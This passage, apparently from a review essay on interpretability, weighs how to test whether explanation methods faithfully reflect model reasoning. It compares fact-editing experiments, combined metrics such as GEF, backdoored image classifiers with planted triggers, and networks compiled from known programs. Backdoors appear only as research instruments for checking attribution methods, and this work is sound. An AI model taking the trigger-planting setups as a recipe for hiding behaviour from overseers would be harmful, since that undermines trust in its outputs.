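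Zaman and Srivastava applied two metrics with yes-or-no results to explanations given after the answer, and the metrics scored between 0 and 0.077. Ties explain much of this, as in the earlier study. When the researchers allowed only yes-or-no results from the filler test, its score on the fact-checking task fell from 0.824 to 0.008. They conclude that continuous metrics are more diagnostic. That is true by their definition, but giving half a point for a tie would be fairer, since a metric that scores two explanations equally hasn't ranked the wrong one higher.

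### Whether the edit took hold

Causal diagnosticity depends on the edit changing the model's reason. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edit by putting the false fact in the prompt, without changing the weights. The edited model is therefore the same network with a different context, and it is more like a model given a hint than one with a backdoor.

To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. A model that treats Berlin as the capital should give the Berlin explanation lower perplexity than the London one. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the false facts in the analogy task conflicted with well-known ones about capital cities. The labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" may therefore be wrong for many analogies, which makes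 it hard to tell whether CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 with Gemma or 0.318 with Qwen on that task is the better result. Perplexity is also indirect evidence, because a model can assign a statement high probability without having used it to answer the question.

The researchers repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that edits the weights. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores and conclude that the editing method makes little difference. But that correlation covers all eight measurements, including two yes-or-no measurements that score close to zero either way. Without those two, the published scores correlate at about −0.37. The score for the filler test drops from 0.824 to 0.459, and the score for cutting the reasoning short drops from 0.752 to 0.484. On the analogy task, the same six measurements correlate at about 0.89, so the effect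 of the editing method depends on the task.

### Combining the metrics

If no metric is reliable alone, one option is to combine several. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) brings a number of widely used faithfulness metrics into one formulation. Shanklin and colleagues describe it as a framework that uses ten metrics to train an explainer. This approach assumes that the metrics are valid and that a compromise between them is useful. For the four-feature model, a different explanation scores best on each metric, so the compromise depends on how much weight each metric gets. An explainer trained on a set of metrics also needs an independent test, because it has been trained to score well on those metrics.

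In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (2025), Hedström, Bommer and colleagues propose a single measure, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF). It builds on existing perturbation tests and scores how well distortions of the explanation align with distortions of the model. They object that current tests ignore the geometry of the model and of the explanations. Both are curved, so the straight-line distance between two explanations may not reflect how different they are. GEF uses differential geometry to correct for this, and it needs no threshold. They applied it to text, images and tables, and to explanations including linear approximations, written explanations from language models and the features of sparse autoencoders.

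A single scale for all of these is useful. But a measure of alignment assumes that the explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, and by a matching amount. Tan's test makes the same assumption, and a linear model is again a counterexample to the assumption's simplest form, since the model's weights never change. Even with a better measure of distance, someone still has to decide which changes in an explanation should accompany which changes in a model. GEF can't be used to confirm its own assumption, so it still needs checking on models whose reasons are known.

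### From a backdoored model to an ordinary one

Researchers can use planted causes to test explanation methods without depending on a metric being right. But the backdoor experiments are meant to help choose a method for ordinary models. That only works if a method that finds a planted trigger, such as a yellow square that makes a model output "tench", is equally good at finding reasons that nobody planted.

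The backdoored model has different weights from a model without the backdoor, and similar accuracy on clean pictures doesn't show that the two produce their answers in the same way. This may be a minor problem in practice, since the training is otherwise the same. The bigger difference is between how the backdoored model labels stamped pictures and how it labels ordinary ones. The trigger is small, strong and in one place, and it produces its label whatever else is in the picture. In an ordinary picture, the evidence for "harvester" may be spread over the wheels, the cab and the hay, and how much each part matters may depend on the others.

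A method can explain a backdoor perfectly and still be useless for explaining a model's ordinary behavior. Suppose a model outputs "tench" whenever it sees the square, and otherwise outputs "harvester" if it sees at least three of five parts of the machine. Occlusion hides one thing at a time. Hiding the square changes the answer, so the square gets full credit and the method passes the backdoor test. In an ordinary photograph with all five parts visible, hiding any one leaves four, which is enough for the model to still output "harvester". Every part therefore scores zero, whereas the Shapley rule would give each a fifth of the credit. This matters because occlusion was the only method that consistently beat an edge detector at locating Casper and colleagues' triggers.

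A method can also score poorly on a backdoor test yet work well on ordinary pictures. This may happen because the network uses only part of the trigger or because, as with LIME, the method's patches are much larger than a small square trigger. A poor score is strong evidence against a method only if the experimenter knows which part of the trigger the network needs, and if the network's reasons for classifying ordinary pictures are no easier for the method to find.

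Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give a more general reason for caution. They measure what they call consistency, which is the chance that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction:

$$m^c(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\bigr)$$

The probability depends on which inputs $x'$ are likely to turn up, so the same explanation method can be more faithful to the same model in one place than in another. They give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. They conclude that faithfulness may need to be reassessed in each setting.

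The same applies to stamped pictures. Suppose a method's consistency averages 1.0 on stamped pictures and 0.6 on ordinary ones, and it never gives the two kinds the same explanation. Its overall score is 0.8 on a test set in which half the pictures are stamped, but 0.6 for users who never see a stamped picture.

### Whether the rankings hold

The order of the methods might carry over from backdoored models to ordinary ones even if the absolute scores don't, but the experiments by Lin and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and He and colleagues give no direct evidence that it does. The first two groups ranked methods on backdoored image classifiers but didn't check whether the ranking held for reasons that an ordinary network had learned by itself. He and colleagues came closer, because one of their three trend tests follows an ordinary network through training. But that test has no known answer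 to compare with, and they looked for methods that did well on the average of all three tests.

The indirect evidence on whether backdoor results carry over to unplanted causes is mostly discouraging. Rankings of explanation methods change even from one planted cause to another. In Bastings and colleagues' experiment, gradient size and LIME tied on both BERT and an LSTM when the rule used a single token. When the rule used an ordered pair of tokens, gradient size was better than LIME at finding them on BERT but worse on the LSTM. In Yang and colleagues' test, gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while path-integration methods did best on traffic signs. Since a ranking can change with the network, the pictures or the number of tokens in the rule, we shouldn't assume without checking that a ranking from planted causes also holds for unplanted ones.

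Some rankings did hold across experiments. Guided Grad-CAM located triggers better than Grad-CAM in two experiments that used different triggers and different scores. The order in which He and colleagues ranked two versions of integrated gradients also held on a network that relied on the background of its pictures, a more diffuse feature than a square. But the experimenters had arranged that background too, and the ranking covered only two methods.

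It is difficult to check directly whether a ranking of methods from backdoor tests holds for an ordinary network, because the correct explanation for that network isn't known. Researchers could vary the planted cause in steps, from one small square to several weak cues that have to occur together, and see when the ranking changes. A method that stays near the top throughout would be a safer choice for an ordinary network than one that ranks high only with the square. Researchers could also run the same removal test on a network before and after planting the backdoor, using ordinary pictures both times. A large change in the ranking would suggest that planting the backdoor had disturbed more than the response to the trigger, though it wouldn't show which method is faithful.

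### Models built from a known program

A backdoor reveals one cause of one output, but if the experimenter builds the whole model to a known design, every step can be compared with the explanation. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with linear regression, where the weights show what each feature contributes. The experimenter can then test a metric cleanly by comparing the true weights with a slightly wrong version of them instead of with random numbers. The drawback is that metrics disagree mainly when features interact, and features don't interact in linear regression.

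Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Because the researchers wrote the program, they know which part of the network carries out each step, and they can test explanations of the network's internal workings as well as input attributions. They can also test the criteria used to judge explanations. Méloux and colleagues found dozens of circuits that perfectly reproduced a tiny trained network's outputs, with no way to tell which one was right. In a compiled network, the intended circuit is known, so any other circuit that passes the same test is a false positive.

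Compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones. Their weights are much tidier than those of an ordinary network, where training can spread one step over many neurons and give one neuron several functions, and the programs they run are simple. A method could do well on a compiled network by exploiting this tidiness, much as a method can do well on a backdoor because the trigger stands out.

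InterpBench uses small transformers trained so that chosen internal parts carry out the steps of a known algorithm. Because the weights are learned, they are closer to those of an ordinary network than compiled weights are. But the experimenter has to check that the training worked, which is unnecessary with a compiler. Zaman and Srivastava had the same worry about their edits. Ordinary networks also aren't trained to follow a neat algorithm, so they may not contain one.

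Knowing the mechanism also doesn't settle every question about attribution. We know exactly how the program that looks for "terrible" or "awful" works, but we still had to choose between scores of 0 and ½ for each word. If we compiled it into a network, we would know which neurons detect each word and how the network combines their outputs. An explanation of those steps could be right or wrong, but a list of word scores would still depend on the same choice.
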